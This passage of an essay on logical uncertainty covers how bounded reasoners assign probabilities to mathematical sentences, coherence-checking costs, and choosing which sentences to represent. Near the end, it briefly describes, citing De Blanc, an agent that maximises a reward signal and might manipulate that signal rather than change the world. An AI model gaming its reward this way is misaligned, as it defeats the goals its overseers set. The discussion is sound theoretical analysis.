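One response is to represent the possibility of a late failure. Suppose H has a prior probability of 0.1, a rival that agrees with H for the first billion cases and then fails has 0.05, and the coin-toss hypothesis has the remaining 0.85. A long run of successes eliminates the coin-toss hypothesis but doesn't distinguish H from its rival, so P(H) levels off at 0.1/0.15, or 2/3. Success in the next case becomes almost certain. The evidence supports predictions about nearby cases much better than it supports the general claim.

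In some parts of mathematics, individual cases are more informative. The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Before it was proved, people had found no counterexamples. MacFie notes that if there were any counterexample, the share of maps of a given size that are counterexamples would approach 1 as the size increased, because a large random map almost certainly contains any particular small map, and a map with a part that needs five colours needs five itself. One large random map that needs only four colours is therefore strong evidence against small counterexamples. Checking Goldbach's conjecture for a large even number doesn't provide similar evidence about smaller ones, because the large number can satisfy the conjecture even if a smaller one doesn't.

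MacFie also discusses an example from Kurt Gödel, the statement that for every n, at least one digit between the nth and n²th digits of π is not 0. Gödel held that the probability that the statement is true converges to 1 as one checks larger and larger n. The logician George Boolos wondered whether it makes sense to ask how probable the statement is after checking a million cases, or when its probability passes 0.999.

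A reasoner can answer Boolos if S contains the hypothesis that the digits of π behave like random draws. For n = 2 there is one digit to check, and it is not 0. For n = 3 there are five digits in between, which would all be 0 with probability 1 in 100,000. For n = 4 there are eleven, and the probabilities keep shrinking so fast that the total for all cases from n = 3 on is still about 1 in 100,000. So on this hypothesis the probability passes 0.999 after a single check, and nearly all of that confidence comes from the hypothesis rather than the check.

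MacFie doubts that such a number is objective. There may be no proof or refutation of Gödel's statement, in which case a bet on it never pays out. If there is one, a program could have the right answer written into it and outperform any estimate made without knowing the answer. MacFie suggests judging methods by how well they do across many problems.

Observations also can't distinguish between theories that make the same predictions. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. If the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, they neither prove nor refute it, and adding either the hypothesis or its negation to them yields no new theorems of arithmetic. The two extended theories therefore make the same predictions about every computation, so no computer result can favour one over the other. Christiano's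 argument works only for mathematical claims that affect what someone could observe.

### From a frequency to a single case

A statistical hypothesis can be in S and still predict nothing about a particular case. Let E be the sentence that a property Q holds of exactly 90% of the numbers from 1 to 10^100, and suppose the reasoner has learned E and nothing else about Q. Hahn considers the number c formed by the last hundred digits of the integer part of π times a huge power of 7, which is easy to describe but far too hard to calculate. Nothing suggests that c is an exception, so Q(c), the sentence that c has Q, should have a probability of about 0.9, but Demski's prior gives it about 0.5.

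Demski's process in effect settles short sentences by coin toss, before it has used up the 10^99 exceptions that E permits. It reaches Q(c) early because c has a short description. Most hundred-digit numbers have no description much shorter than their digits, so the process reaches sentences about them late.

The scheme gives each short statement a 0.5 probability of being an exception. Under the scheme, the expected number of exceptions among a thousand short statements is about 500, where 100 would be reasonable, and a total below 400 is practically impossible. Hahn's description of the scheme as "extremely confident" that short statements are exceptions is therefore fair for the group, though too strong for any single statement.

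The figure of 0.5 also holds only if no simple rule accounts for E. One rule that would account for it is that Q holds of every number not divisible by 10. A reasoner that believed this, but could not work out the last digit of c, would give Q(c) a probability of 0.9. But the problem returns once observations have ruled out such rules and Q looks patternless.

Switching to maximum entropy doesn't solve the problem for a bounded reasoner. That method gives 0.9 if the truth table includes every instance, but nobody can store 10^100 sentences. To see what happens when some are missing, suppose there are ten otherwise unrelated sentences, and the reasoner knows that exactly nine are true but represents only k of the ten. For k up to 9, this knowledge rules out only the rows in which more than one of the k sentences is false. That leaves k + 1 rows, and each represented sentence is true in k of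 them.

| Sentences represented, out of ten | Probability of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 5/6 |
| 9 or 10 | 9/10 |

The reasoner reaches the right answer only when it represents nine of the ten. In Hahn's example, E does not rule out any row until S contains more than 10^99 instances, so Q(c) stays at 1/2 for any set a reasoner could store.

The missing ingredient is a number. Demski and Garrabrant point out that Bayesian testing requires each hypothesis to declare what probabilities it gives to which observations, and E declares none for Q(c). The reasoner can add the conjunction "E and Q(c)" to S, but logic allows this any probability from 0 to P(E). To get the right prediction, the reasoner must set

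P(E and Q(c)) = 0.9 × P(E).

The 0.9 comes from a further rule, which philosophers call direct inference. If the reasoner knows only which group a case belongs to, it assigns the case that group's frequency.

The reasoner needs the rule both to predict from E and to learn about it. Suppose it is unsure of E and checks ten numbers, of which the first nine have the property and the last does not. With the rule, the probability of this result given E is 0.9^9 × 0.1, or about 0.039. If the cases are coin tosses, the probability is 1/1,024, so the result favours E by a factor of about 40. Without the rule, the reasoner treats the ten cases as coin tosses even when it assumes E, so the result doesn't change the probability of E.

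Hahn prefers to fix this by stating the 90% as a weighted figure, in which short instances count for more. The thousand shortest instances are a negligible fraction of 10^100, so half of them could be exceptions without affecting a plain count. They carry much more of the weight, so a weighted figure of 90% would rule out half of them being exceptions. But this changes what the reasoner has learned. If its evidence is a plain count, it still needs a way to get from that count to the weighted figure.

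Another of Hahn's ideas uses data compression. A list of a thousand statements, each true with probability 0.9, is more predictable than a thousand coin tosses, so a good code can record it in about 470 binary digits on average. If the reasoner represented those digits as sentences, settled them by tossing coins, and decoded the result, about 90% of the original statements would come out true. Hahn considered this less promising than the weighted count. The compression method would require S to include the code sentences, or the reasoner to settle statements in groups.

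Direct inference also requires the reasoner to choose the right group. Suppose it learns that Q holds of only half of the primes in the range. About one in 230 numbers in that range is prime. If the reasoner knows only that d is a hundred-digit number, 0.9 is still the right probability for Q(d). A computer can test whether d is prime in well under a second. If d is prime, the probability of Q(d) should fall to 0.5, and if d isn't prime, the probability should rise to 0.902. The reasoner can make either change only if S contains the sentence "d is prime".

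## What a larger set costs

Adding "d is prime" to S takes more computation than just testing whether d is prime. The new sentence's probability must also be consistent with the probabilities of the sentences already in S, and the computation needed to make them all consistent can grow much faster than the set.

### Exact coherence

The most direct way to stay coherent is to keep a truth table with a probability for every row. A table for fifty logically independent sentences has 2^50 rows, or about 1.1 × 10^15. At eight bytes a row, it would take up about nine million gigabytes, and adding another independent sentence would double that.

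Logical relations between sentences can shrink the table. If the fifty sentences form a chain in which each implies the next, every sentence after the first true one is also true. Each row is then determined by where the true sentences begin, if there are any, so only 51 rows are possible. But the reasoner still has to find out which rows are impossible, which is also hard in general.

A reasoner could instead store one number per sentence and check only that some assignment of probabilities to the rows of a truth table would produce those numbers. George Boole formulated this problem in 1854, and Nilsson brought it to computer scientists in 1986. *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) repeats an example of Nilsson's. If A has probability 0.8 and B has 0.3, "A implies B" can't have probability 0.6. A is true and B false with probability at least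 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and "A implies B" is false in those cases, so its probability is at most 0.5.

Georgakopoulos and colleagues show that if any truth table fits the probabilities of m sentences, then one with at most m + 1 rows of nonzero probability also fits. For fifty sentences, anyone given the right 51 rows could quickly check that they fit. But finding those rows is hard because the problem is NP-complete. A fast method for solving it would also solve a large class of scheduling, routing and logic problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Every known algorithm for such problems takes more than polynomial time in the worst case.

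Probabilities make the problem harder than it is in ordinary logic. Suppose every sentence on a list has the form "p or q", where p and q are basic sentences or their negations. A program can quickly tell whether all the sentences on such a list can be true together. With probabilities attached, even this case is NP-complete. The proof uses graph colouring, which amounts to timetabling exams. Given a list of exams and the pairs that share a student, can three time slots hold them all without a clash? The proof turns this into a question about coherence:

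1. For each exam, write three sentences that put it in the morning, the afternoon and the evening, and give each a probability of 1/3.
2. Give probability 1 to the sentences that forbid an exam from having two slots.
3. Give probability 1 to the sentences that forbid two clashing exams from sharing a slot.

An exam's three slot sentences exclude one another and their probabilities sum to 1, so exactly one of them is true in every row with nonzero probability. Any such row is a workable timetable. Conversely, rotating the slots of a workable timetable gives two more, and assigning 1/3 to each of the three timetables produces the required probabilities. The probabilities are therefore coherent exactly when a workable timetable exists. The three probabilities of 1/3 require each exam to have a slot, which no sentence on the list does and a single "p or q" sentence could not express.

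One can also show that probabilities are incoherent by finding bets that lose whatever happens. In Nilsson's example, the reasoner would consider it fair to pay 0.8 for a ticket worth 1 if A is true, pay 0.6 for a similar ticket on "A implies B", and sell one on B for 0.3. These trades cost it 1.1 in total, and the net payout from the tickets is at most 1 in any row. Confirming a sure loss requires finding the row in which the bets pay the most, which is itself NP-hard. Georgakopoulos and colleagues show that a program able to do this search would need to run it only about m² log m times to determine whether m probabilities are coherent.

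The amount of computation also depends on how the sentences are connected. Suppose again that the sentences have the form "p or q", and that a line joins any two basic sentences that occur together in one. If the lines form a tree, with no loops, the method of Georgakopoulos and colleagues checks coherence in polynomial time. Adding a sentence takes little extra work if it only links one new basic sentence to the tree, but can take much more if it closes a loop.

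Weakening the probability axioms does not remove the difficulty. In *A logic for reasoning about probabilities*, Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo (1988) formalise the propositional part of Nilsson's logic and prove that deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is NP-complete. The problem is still NP-complete when they replace probabilities with Dempster-Shafer belief functions, which allow the degrees of belief in A and "not A" to sum to less than 1.

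In first-order logic, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a probability assignment is coherent, even when S contains a single sentence. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it is provable. It follows that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence, whether it is consistent. An algorithm that checked coherence could do this, because assigning a sentence probability 1 is coherent exactly when the sentence is consistent.

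Limiting how deeply sentences nest "all" and "some" makes the number of possibilities finite but still unmanageably large. *On Learning to Prove* assigns probabilities to an exhaustive list of such possibilities, taken from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. With three properties there are eight kinds of thing, and each possibility at the lowest level specifies which kinds exist, so there are 255 possibilities in which at least one kind exists. If the language also describes relations between things, each possibility at a further level of nesting specifies which of the previous level's possibilities occur, so the number of possibilities is roughly 2 to the power of the previous number. The space this representation needs therefore grows faster than exponentially with the depth of nesting.

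### Checking small groups

Local consistency replaces the single large table with many small ones. In the simplest version, the reasoner keeps a four-row table for each pair of sentences and requires the tables to agree where they overlap, so the table for A and B must give A the same probability as the table for A and C. Each table also includes the probability of the conjunction, which the reasoner needs to update one sentence on the other.

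Fifty sentences form 1,225 pairs, and each pair needs a table of four entries, for 4,900 entries in total. The 19,600 triples need eight entries each, for a total of 156,800. For groups of a fixed size d, the number of entries grows roughly as n^d, where n is the number of sentences, so doubling the set multiplies the entries by about four for pairs and eight for triples. Adding a fifty-first sentence adds 200 entries to the pair tables, 9,800 to the triple tables, and about 1.1 × 10^15 to the full truth table.

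A reasoner with limited memory therefore has to choose between more sentences and larger groups. With room for 156,800 entries, it has these options:

| Groups it checks | Largest set it can hold |
|---|---|
| Pairs | 280 |
| Triples | 50 |
| Groups of four | 23 |
| All sentences together | 17 |

The requirements on small tables are linear: entries can't be negative, each table must sum to 1, and overlapping tables must give the same totals for the sentences they share. Linear programming can find numbers that meet these conditions in polynomial time. Computer scientists call this a linear relaxation of the original problem, because every coherent assignment meets the conditions but some incoherent ones do too.

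Tables for pairs of sentences can miss an inconsistency among three. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo each voted yes or no on a motion, and the reasoner believes that each pair voted differently. For each pair, it gives probability 1/2 to "yes, no" and 1/2 to "no, yes". Every table sums to 1, and all the tables agree that each person voted yes with probability 1/2. But with three voters and two options, at least two people must have voted the same way. The problem is visible in a table for all three voters, because each of its eight rows contains a matching pair and so contradicts one of the reasoner's beliefs.

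The test based on squares finds this error without a triple table. If yes counts as 1 and no as −1, the product of two votes is 1 when they match and −1 when they differ. The square of the sum of the three votes can't be negative, so its average can't be either. That average equals 3 plus twice the sum of the three average products. If every pair were certain to differ, it would be 3 − 6 = −3, which is impossible. Computer scientists call the full version of this test a semidefinite relaxation.

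The squares test is not exact either. Suppose each pair of voters differs with probability q. In any actual vote, at most two of the three pairs differ, so q can be at most 2/3. The squares test allows q to be as high as 3/4. With five voters, the most even split is three against two, which makes six of the ten pairs differ, so the true limit falls to 0.6. The limits under each test are:

| Test | Three voters | Five voters |
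|---|---|---|
| Pair tables | 1 | 1 |
| Squares | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Triple tables | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Tables for groups of four | not applicable | 0.667 |
| Full truth table | 0.667 | 0.6 |

Triple tables are stricter than the squares test for three voters but looser for five. Moving from triples to groups of four doesn't change the limit for five voters, although it doubles each table from 8 entries to 16. A reasoner therefore can't assume that each increase in group size improves its probabilities.

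No fixed group size is always enough to reveal every inconsistency, unless NP-complete problems have fast solutions. If groups of ten were enough, the reasoner could check coherence in polynomial time, which almost no computer scientist expects to be possible. Checking is easier when the pairwise links form a tree, because pair tables that agree on their overlaps then always fit together into a full distribution. The reasoner can draw a truth value for one sentence, use the pair tables to draw values for its neighbours, and continue outwards. It never returns to a sentence it has already settled, so no conflict can arise. The reasoner can also save work by dividing S into parts and checking each separately.

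### Limiting case splits

A different approach limits how many times the reasoner may argue by cases. Baldi and Hosni (2022), in *A Logic-Based Tractable Approximation of Probability*, introduce it with a puzzle by Hector Levesque. Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person?

More than 80% of people answer wrongly, and most of those say that the answer can't be determined. The puzzle doesn't specify whether Anne is married, but the answer is yes either way. If she is married, she is a married person looking at George, who is not. If she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her.

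Depth-bounded logics classify arguments by the number k of nested case splits they need. At depth 0, the reasoner uses only the information it holds and what follows from it trivially, as "A" follows from "A and B". At depth 1, the reasoner may also suppose that a sentence is true, then that the sentence is false, and keep whatever follows in both cases. At depth 2, it may split again within each case. The puzzle needs depth 1. As k increases without limit, the logic approaches ordinary propositional logic.

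Deriving the contradiction about the three voters also takes only one split, on Ann's vote. If she voted yes, Ben and Cleo both voted no, and if she voted no, they both voted yes. Both cases are impossible because Ben and Cleo voted differently. One split is still enough for 49 people sitting in a circle, each of whom voted differently from both neighbours. Ann's vote determines the next person's, and so on around the circle to her other neighbour, who must then have voted the same way as Ann, which is a contradiction.

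Depth in this sense has little to do with the length of a proof. Getting from "A" and "A implies B" to "B" requires no case split, so a depth-0 reasoner that holds the necessary implications can follow a thousand such steps. Elga and Rayo's problem of long chains of obvious steps therefore remains. A computation is also such a chain. A depth-0 reasoner could work out a program's result by following its steps, but S would be enormous because it would need a sentence for every bit of the computer's memory at every step.

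Fixing k limits the search. With fifty sentences to split on, there are 100 branches at depth 1, since each sentence can be true or false. At depth 2, each branch leaves 49 sentences, which gives 100 × 98 = 9,800 branches, and at depth 3 there are 940,800. For n sentences and a fixed k, the number grows roughly as (2n)^k. Adding a sentence increases the computation at every depth above 0, but a well-chosen one can also make a useful split available. For example, a reasoner can solve the puzzle by splitting on "Anne is married" only if S includes that sentence.

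Baldi and Hosni build degrees of belief on top of these logics, writing B_k for the degree of belief at depth k. Unlike probabilities, the degrees of belief in two incompatible sentences don't have to add up to the degree of belief in their disjunction, so the reasoner can represent ignorance. Suppose an urn contains one-third red balls and two-thirds yellow or green balls in an unknown proportion. The reasoner can give 2/3 to "yellow or green" without dividing it between the two colours.

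Baldi and Hosni prove that a hierarchy of depth-bounded belief functions can approximate any probability function over a finite propositional language, and that under certain conditions such a hierarchy determines a probability function in the limit. They also prove that the main reasoning tasks at a fixed depth are tractable under restrictions they consider mild. The tractability comes from changing the logic. When Fagin and colleagues dropped additivity but kept ordinary logic, their problem remained NP-complete.

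The results cover only propositional logic, so they don't provide a method for sentences about all numbers. Also, at any finite depth, the reasoner's degrees of belief may not be probabilities, so it can't use them to calculate an expected value in the usual way.

### When more sentences make the probabilities worse

Adding sentences can reduce accuracy if the reasoner checks only some of their connections. Suppose S contains X, Y and "Y implies X", and the reasoner knows nothing about X or Y. The reasoner treats the three sentences as independent, each with probability 1/2, which gives eight equally likely rows. X is true in four of them.

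Now suppose the reasoner notices only one connection, that Y and "Y implies X" together give X. It removes the single row in which Y and "Y implies X" are true but X is false. X is true in four of the seven remaining rows, so P(X) rises from 1/2 to 4/7, or about 0.57, even though the reasoner has learned nothing that favours X.

The rise occurs because the reasoner has used only part of the meaning of "Y implies X". That sentence is false only when Y is true and X is false, which rules out three more rows:

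| Fact the reasoner has checked | Rows left | P(X) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1/2 |
| Y and "Y implies X" give X | 7 | 4/7 |
| X gives "Y implies X" | 5 | 2/5 |
| "Not Y" gives "Y implies X" | 4 | 1/2 |

Full checking restores the correct value, but P(X) is further from 1/2 after two checks than after one. In the earlier case, by contrast, adding a sentence that implied A raised P(A) to 2/3. That shift came from maximum entropy itself and remained after full checking.

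The error grows with the size of the set. Suppose the reasoner adds k unrelated sentences Y1, Y2, ..., Yk and an implication from each to X, and checks only the first kind of connection. If X is true, each pair of new sentences has four permitted combinations. If X is false, each has three. The probability of X is therefore

P(X) = 4^k / (4^k + 3^k).

| Pairs added | P(X), partial check | P(X), full check |
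|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

With ten pairs, the reasoner is 95% confident of a sentence it has no evidence about. If sentences like X are true half the time, it will be badly wrong in half of these cases, and it would have done better representing X alone.

In this example, the reasoner can fix the problem with little computation by tossing coins only for X and the Y sentences, then working out the truth of each implication from them. That doesn't help when the connection is hard to see. Suppose Z is equivalent to "Y implies X", but the proof that Z and Y give X is short while the proof of the converse is very long. A reasoner that checks only short proofs will find the first and miss the second, and P(X) will stay at 4/7.

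### One parameter or two

The 4/7 example comes from a dispute in the comments on *Intelligence metrics with naturalized induction*. The post's coin-toss method keeps only the assignments with no contradiction of length D or less, where D is what the post calls the "depth of analysis". A commenter said that two parts of the method grow, a finite set of sentences and a consistency check, and assumed for the sake of argument that the check grows much faster.

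The author replied, "I don't see the need for 2 parameters." The method always covers every sentence, and D is the only parameter to choose. Only finitely many sentences can appear in a contradiction of length D or less, and the rest keep probability 1/2.

One parameter is enough to define the probabilities, but it is a poor way to limit the computation they require. In a language with twenty symbols, there are about 10^13 strings of ten symbols. Even if only one string in a million is a sentence, a depth great enough to cover sentences of that length brings in about ten million of them. A reasoner with two parameters can include one long sentence that matters without including millions of irrelevant short ones. Another commenter raised a similar concern, that a real agent will need a way to limit the length of the proofs it uses. The author answered that the definition counts assignments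 free of short contradictions and doesn't depend on proofs. This answers an objection to the definition, but an agent still has to identify those assignments.

The two also disagreed about whether P(X) converges as D increases. The commenter used the 4/7 example to argue that it doesn't. Whenever P(X) returns to 1/2, there is a new and more complicated Y, and removing the contradiction between Y, "Y implies X" and "not X" pushes P(X) back up to 4/7. An earlier version of the argument concluded that P(X) could converge only to 0 or 1.

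The author objected that this can't be right for a symbol X that no axiom mentions. Every consistent assignment in which X is true has a counterpart in which X is false, so P(X) should stay at about 1/2. The commenter accepted the symmetry but took it as further evidence that the probabilities don't converge, since a limit of 0 or 1 would violate it. The author replied that the symmetry holds at least approximately at each depth, not only in the limit.

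The author has the better argument on this example. For every contradiction between Y, "Y implies X" and "not X", there is another between Y, "Y implies not X" and X. Each contains one "not", so they have the same length if length means the total number of symbols in the conflicting sentences. If a reasoner removes both at the same depth, and each contradiction has its own Y, twelve assignments remain in which X is true and twelve in which it is false, so P(X) stays at 1/2. The commenter's argument shows that P(X) can keep moving if the reasoner removes contradictions one at a time, as a real reasoner would have to. Neither side claimed a finished proof. The commenter's argument doesn't show that the probabilities fail to converge as D increases, and the symmetry doesn't show that they converge for sentences that the axioms constrain.

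The author also said that convergence doesn't matter as long as the agent's utility function (its measure of how good each outcome is) is computable. Enough depth then settles every question the utility depends on. This helps a bounded reasoner less, because it may have to act long before it reaches that depth.

Making a reasoner's probabilities converge to 1 on some true sentences can force them to be low on others. The author guessed that a statement about all numbers would approach probability 1 if each of its instances were provable. The commenter replied that any convergent distribution with this property also gives some true sentences a probability that tends to 0, and credited the result to Will Sawin at a MIRI workshop. A report on the result by Sawin and Demski, which MIRI released in December 2014, concerns two forms of statement. The simpler form is "every n passes this test",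 as in Goldbach's conjecture. The other is "for every n there is an m that passes this test", as in the claim that there is always a larger pair of primes that differ by 2. Sawin and Demski prove that if a reasoner becomes certain of every true statement of the simpler form and meets some plausible coherence conditions, it must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true statements of the other form.

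Another proposal in the comments guarantees convergence with a rule for which sentence to change when a conflict appears. The reasoner lists sentences from shortest to longest and tosses a coin to decide whether each is true. Whenever it finds a contradiction, it reverses the value of only the sentence involved that comes latest in the list. In the 4/7 example, it settles X and Y first and corrects "Y implies X" to match them, so P(X) stays at 1/2 however many such pairs it adds. For every m, the values of the first m sentences eventually stop changing, but no program can calculate in general when. The method also settles short sentences by coin toss before it considers longer ones, so it is likely to misapply known frequencies in the same way as Demski's.

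## Which sentences to include: observations, values and explanatory hypotheses

The methods described so far all start from a set of sentences that someone has already chosen. *Top down and bottom up logical probabilities* summarizes Christiano's method, whose first step is to use "some process" to choose the sentences. Demski's method, in the same post, begins with a set of sentences "to care about". Neither method includes a rule for choosing the sentences, though a reasoner with limited memory may have room for only a few dozen or a few hundred.

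One proposal is to choose sentences by what the reasoner needs them for. A reasoner that has to act on evidence needs three kinds:

- Observation sentences report what it can perceive or measure. They let evidence enter.
- Value sentences state what its preferences depend on. They let it compare the results of its actions.
- Explanatory hypotheses describe what might lie behind the observations and affect the values. They connect the evidence to the results.

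### A farmer and a barometer

A farmer has to decide whether to irrigate a dry field. The set S contains "the barometer is falling" as an observation, "the crop survives" as a value and "a storm front is arriving" as a hypothesis. Before looking at the barometer, the farmer gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.25. The barometer falls with probability 0.9 if a front is arriving and 0.1 if not. Irrigation usually saves the crop in dry weather, but if a storm follows, the extra water can drown the roots.

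If the barometer is falling, Bayes' theorem raises the probability of a front to

(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.75.

The farmer can then average the crop's chances over the two possibilities. The first two rows below are the farmer's assumptions, and the other three follow from them.

| Situation | Crop survives if irrigated | Crop survives if not |
|---|---|---|
| A front is arriving | 0.50 | 0.90 |
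| No front is arriving | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| The farmer has not looked at the barometer | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| The barometer is falling | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| The barometer is not falling | 0.89 | 0.32 |

So the farmer should irrigate unless the barometer is falling.

Without the observation sentence, the farmer can look at the barometer but cannot update on the reading. The probability of a front stays at 0.25, so the farmer irrigates every evening. On evenings when the barometer is falling, the crop's chance of survival is 0.60 instead of 0.75. Averaged over all evenings, the chance drops from 0.845 to 0.80.

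If S lacks the value sentence, the farmer can work out that a front is probably on its way but has no reason to prefer either action. The sentence "the soil is wet tomorrow" would be a poor substitute. Irrigation makes it certain, so the farmer would irrigate even with a storm approaching.

Removing the hypothesis does less damage when there is only one sign to watch. A farmer with good records could store the figures 0.60 and 0.75 directly and make the same decision without knowing what a storm front is. But ten yes-or-no signs have 1,024 combinations, and the farmer would need a survival figure for each combination under each of the two actions, 2,048 in all. With the hypothesis, the farmer needs only 25 numbers: two for each sign, one for the starting probability of a front, and four for survival. This saving assumes that the signs are independent of one another once the farmer knows whether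 a front is arriving.

The hypothesis also lets the farmer use evidence from people who have never grown the crop. A sailor can report how often the barometer falls before a front, but that figure is useless to a farmer whose records link barometer readings only to harvests. The hypothesis also helps when the barometer falls for another reason. Air pressure drops with height, so a barometer falls when someone carries it up a hill. A farmer who knows that this has happened can return the probability of a front to 0.25 and irrigate, which gives the crop a 0.80 chance. A farmer who has stored only the rule "don't irrigate when the barometer is falling" will leave the field dry, which gives the crop a 0.45 chance.

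Observation, value and explanatory hypothesis are roles, and the same sentence can play different roles for different reasoners. For a meteorologist with a satellite picture, "a storm front is arriving" is close to an observation. According to *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, nearly all the concepts in a working model of the world are latent. If so, many value sentences are latent too. For example, the farmer has to judge from the look of the leaves whether the crop has survived.

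S must also contain sentences outside these three kinds. The farmer needs a sentence for each available action, the conjunctions used in updating, and intermediate sentences such as "the roots are waterlogged", which links irrigation and a storm to the death of the crop. These are easier to find once the reasoner has chosen the other sentences, because it then knows what needs connecting.

### Choosing by length

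The simplest alternative is to include every sentence up to a given length. This requires no judgement about which sentences matter, and a high enough limit will include any given sentence. But the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. The sentence "a storm front is arriving" has 25 characters, and there are about 6 × 10^35 strings of that length made up of English letters and spaces, most of them gibberish.

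The farmer could get round this by giving the storm front a one-letter name, which would put the hypothesis among the first sentences on the list. But then somebody has to decide that storm fronts deserve a short name and the colour of the barn does not, which is the decision the rule was meant to avoid. Length in a natural language is still some guide to what earlier speakers found useful, because people tend to have short words for things they mention often. It is less of a guide to a problem those speakers never faced.

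### Choosing by subformula

*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* frames the problem as finding what probability one sentence, the query, should have given the probabilities of some others. This suggests including the query, the given sentences and the subformulas of both, which are the smaller sentences they are built from. Baldi and Hosni define subformulas step by step. The immediate parts of "A and B" are A and B, the immediate part of "not A" is A, and the process continues until only basic sentences are left. The resulting set is small because a sentence cannot have more subformulas than it has symbols.

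Suppose the farmer's query is "if the barometer is falling and I do not irrigate, the crop survives". Its subformulas include the observation, the action and the value, but not the storm front. The rule can only include hypotheses that already appear in the query or the given sentences.

Representing only the parts of the given sentences and the question can also miss a sentence that a deduction needs. In Levesque's puzzle about Jack, Anne and George, the reasoner has to split on "Anne is married". That sentence is not part of any given sentence, and the question is only whether some married person is looking at some unmarried person. Writing the question out for every pair of people would include it. Baldi and Hosni's own definition allows the reasoner to split on any sentence of the language, and on a different one in each branch, so it doesn't specify which sentence to try.

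A theorem that Gerhard Gentzen proved in the 1930s supports the subformula rule. He showed how to rewrite any proof in first-order logic so that it uses only subformulas of its premises and conclusion, if "Anne is married" counts as a subformula of "someone is married". But the rewriting removes the lemmas, and some proofs become enormously longer without them. A reasoner that follows the rule therefore keeps S small but may need longer proofs, which is a bad trade-off if it can check only short ones. Longer proofs don't help at all with missing explanatory hypotheses, because the reasoner can't arrive at the hypothesis of a storm front by deduction from the farmer's query.

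### Choosing by a range of questions

Another rule starts from a detailed model and a fixed range of questions, and keeps only the sentences that a simplified model needs to give the same answers. A weather service may track the air pressure at a million points, but a farmer who only wants to know whether to irrigate may need just one sentence about the weather front.

Suppose the detailed model distinguishes strong fronts from weak ones. The farmer can safely treat them as one if they affect the crop equally, or if nothing the farmer can observe helps to tell them apart. In the second case, the survival figure for "a front" is an average that no available evidence would change. But if the farmer starts to watch the wind, and the wind rises earlier before strong fronts, the simplified model may begin to give wrong answers.

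This is the most promising of the alternatives and is closely related to the three-kind proposal. The value sentences and observation sentences together determine a range of questions, such as how likely the crop is to survive given a falling barometer, and the hypotheses are whatever the reasoner needs to answer them. The rule adds a test of whether two hypotheses are worth distinguishing. Its weakness is that someone must have the detailed model to apply the test. A farmer can use meteorologists' work, but a reasoner on its own would need the large set of sentences to find out which small set would be enough.

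### Relevance that appears too late

The three-kind proposal has the same difficulty, because a reasoner often cannot tell whether a sentence is relevant until it has done the reasoning. A blocked ditch behind the field seems irrelevant to irrigation until the farmer works out where the storm water would go.

Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, approaches the problem through a parable by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot's spare battery is in a room with a time bomb, and both are on the same wagon. The robot pulls the wagon out, and the bomb comes with it. The robot knew where the bomb was but had not inferred that moving the wagon would move the bomb too. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its actions. It proves that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and the bomb explodes while it is working out how many times the wheels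 will turn. A third robot has a program for ignoring irrelevant conclusions, but its bomb explodes while it sits outside the room listing thousands of them to ignore.

Greco replies that this problem isn't specific to probability. Dennett's robots have plain yes-or-no beliefs and fail anyway. Chess involves no uncertainty about the results of a move, yet nobody can choose a move by searching every possible continuation. Greco borrows the idea of a "small world" from Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book is a foundation of modern decision theory. A small world is a simplified version of a decision, with few enough possibilities to analyse. The agent first settles on a small world and then calculates with probabilities within it, at least approximately. Savage said he could not formulate criteria for selecting small worlds, and he suspected it was a matter of judgement and experience.

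This answers anyone who hopes to avoid the problem by giving up probabilities. It doesn't tell a reasoner how to choose, and Greco describes the first stage as a black box that nobody yet understands well. The three-kind proposal helps here because it gives the search a starting point. A robot that began from the value sentence "the battery survives" would ask what could destroy the battery, identify the bomb, and then ask where the bomb will be after the wagon moves. It would never consider the colour of the walls, so it would not have to spend time rejecting it. If a reasoner considers five possible causes of a value sentence and five possible causes of each of those, it has 31 sentences to deal with. In the same way, the farmer can get from the crop to the water around its roots, and from there to the ditch.

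However, working backwards finds only causes that the reasoner thinks of and that lie within a few steps. This fails for some questions in mathematics. The proof of Fermat's last theorem, for example, depends on a connection with elliptic curves that Gerhard Frey proposed only in the 1980s, and nothing in the theorem's statement suggests that elliptic curves are relevant. The objection holds for such questions, and the best a bounded reasoner can do is be ready to change which sentences it represents.

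### When values and hypotheses use different terms

The proposal also assumes that hypotheses have consequences for the value sentences. This assumption may fail when the reasoner finds a better theory. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its predictions improve, but it can no longer tell which states it prefers. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the stock of things and states that a model of the world contains.

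One possible solution is to state the values entirely in terms of what the agent perceives, since its possible perceptions stay the same when its theory changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, does this by maximising a reward signal. The value sentences would then be observation sentences. De Blanc rejects this idea because people want an agent to make changes in the world, and the signal only stands in for those changes. An agent might manipulate the signal instead. For example, a farmer whose value sentence was "the field looks green from the house" could make it true by painting the field.

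De Blanc's own proposal is to translate the new model's states into the old ones:

1. Describe each model as a finite list of hidden states, with probabilities for how each action changes the state and for what the agent perceives in it.
2. Look for a translation in each direction, so that translating a state, predicting with the other model and translating back gives nearly the same result as predicting directly. The translations should also preserve what the agent expects to perceive. The measure of error is Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.
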